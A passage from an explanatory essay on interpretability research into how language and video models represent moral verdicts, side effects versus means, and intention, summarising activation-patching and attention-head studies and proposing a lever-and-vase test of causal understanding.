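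Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli looked for this asymmetry in open language models before and after fine-tuning (*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). They used 80 short scenarios, half with a bad side effect and half with a good one. In one, a man releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies and not caring. The table shows the gap between the average ratings for bad and good side effects.

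| | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning introduces the asymmetry. The fine-tuned models clearly have it, but the small gaps in the first column are harder to interpret. A pretrained model continues text and may not treat the prompt as a question to answer. If its ratings barely depended on the scenario, the gap would also be close to zero. Researchers could test whether the pretrained models' ratings reflect intention at all by checking whether they are higher for plainly deliberate acts than for accidents.

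To find where the asymmetry arises, the researchers ran each scenario through both versions of a model and copied the pretrained version's activations at one layer into the fine-tuned version. At the best layer, the gap fell to zero for Llama and Mistral and to 0.03 for the smaller Gemma. Because a layer's activations contain the results of all earlier layers, the patched network is in effect the pretrained model up to that layer and the fine-tuned model after it. The experiment therefore shows that the fine-tuned later layers don't produce the asymmetry from pretrained activations. Although the researchers describe the bias as localised in a few middle-to-late layers, the experiment doesn't show that the patched layer contains it.

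The patched models' average scores on four standard tests were only 0.2 to 1.5 points below those of the fine-tuned models, but some individual scores changed more. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 56 to 46 percent, while its scores on two other tests rose, so the patch removed more than a bias about intention.

Every outcome in these scenarios is a side effect, so the study doesn't test whether the models distinguish side effects from means. But it does show that a probe meant to find a variable for intention could learn how bad the outcome is instead of what the agent was trying to do, if it is trained on a fine-tuned model's own judgments of intention.

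### A moral verdict is not a causal role

Moral verdicts are easier to find in a model than intentions. In many studies, researchers call a neuron or feature "moral" if it responds differently to moral and neutral text, or if editing it changes a moral answer. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (November 2026), Liga, Yu and Magnini tested whether such components are specific to morality. They gave 14 open models pairs of short phrases that differ by a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs involved a moral standard, while others involved prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence.

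Copying each attention head's output from one phrase to the other identified the ten heads in each model that most affected the moral answer. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs equaled their share on the other judgments when the prompt contained the word "morally", and was 0.90 times that share when it didn't. Removing these heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable actions on ETHICS, an existing set of moral scenarios, by 37 to 39 percent, while removing random heads reduced it by 1 to 3 percent. The models therefore use these heads for moral judgments, but as part of a general mechanism for judging whether something is good or bad.

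The models also contained information about which standard applied. When asked what a phrase was a matter of, they chose the same standard as human annotators 81 to 92 percent of the time. Removing this information from one layer weakened the moral verdict by only 2 to 11 percent in seven of the eight models tested.

None of the pairs varied whether a harm was a means, so the study leaves open whether the models represent this. A probe that correctly separated the switch from the footbridge wouldn't answer the question either, because people also judge the two cases differently. To separate causal role from verdict, researchers need examples in which the two disagree:

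| | Harm is a means | Harm is a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Most people would approve | A firefighter breaks a window to reach a child | A bystander throws the switch |
| Most people would object | A bystander pushes a man off the footbridge | A driver speeds to a film and hits a cyclist |

A probe for verdicts would group the firefighter case with the switch case, whereas a probe for means would group it with the footbridge case, because the firefighter has to break the window to free the child. A probe that groups the cases by means might still be detecting phrases such as "to reach", so researchers would have to vary the wording and test whether editing the variable changes the model's predictions.

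### An experiment on the whole graph

Researchers have read some parts of an action-and-effect graph from trained networks. Latent action codes can capture an agent's movements, mainly when little else moves or when some labels are available. Probes can read many outcomes, and editing the representations of some of them changes the output as it should, most convincingly in small networks and in stories about who knows what. Edits can also change a moral verdict. Researchers have not yet found the arrows between physical outcomes, or any variable that distinguishes a means from a side effect or represents what an agent intends. Current models can often state these things in words, but their answers don't show how they reached them.

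The loop case suggests a way to test all the parts together. In a simulated scene, a cart rolls towards five small vases. Someone pulls a lever that diverts the cart onto a side track, where it cracks a large vase and is stopped by it. In one version, the side track ends just behind the large vase. In the other, it loops back to the small ones. The action and the results are the same in both versions, nobody pushes anything, and the pictures differ only in a short stretch of track. But the cracked vase is a side effect in the first version and a means in the second.

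Researchers would look for variables representing the lever and the collision in a pretrained video model, using other scenes with levers and collisions, and then edit those variables in the two test scenes. The correct predictions are the ones in the trolley table, with the dead end replacing the switch and the loop replacing the footbridge. If the edit keeps the lever from moving, the cart should hit the five small vases in both versions. If the edit leaves the lever pulled but makes the cart miss the large vase, the small vases should survive in the dead-end version and break in the loop version.

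Because the same edit has to produce opposite results, it can't succeed by copying a finished outcome such as "small vases intact". Each pair of scenes should count as one test, since a model that always predicted intact vases after the second edit would be right in half of the scenes but in none of the pairs. The edit would also have to last long enough for the cart to go round the loop, unlike the edits in Rayworld that faded after one frame. Random edits of the same size would serve as a comparison. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) recommends similar tests for any world model learned from passive video, including tests of new actions, interventions on objects and delayed effects.

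A language model could take the same test with written descriptions of the scenes, which could also be changed to alter its verdict without altering the causal structure. If the large vase is priceless instead of worthless, people will judge the lever-puller more harshly, but the causal arrows stay the same. Changing the vase's value should therefore change a variable for the verdict but not one for means.

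Testing for intention requires one more lever, which sends the cart onto an empty track. Earlier scenes would show two people with this option, one who always uses the empty track and one who always aims for a vase. In the test scene the empty track is closed, so both pull the same lever with the same results, like the two cars that hit the dog. If the model represents their intentions, swapping the relevant activations between the two people should leave its prediction for this scene unchanged but reverse its prediction of what each will do when the empty track reopens.

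If editing the lever worked in both versions but editing the collision did not, the model would probably have learned what the lever does without representing how the collision protects the small vases. It could predict the results of the action correctly and still have no basis for classifying the harm as a means or a side effect.
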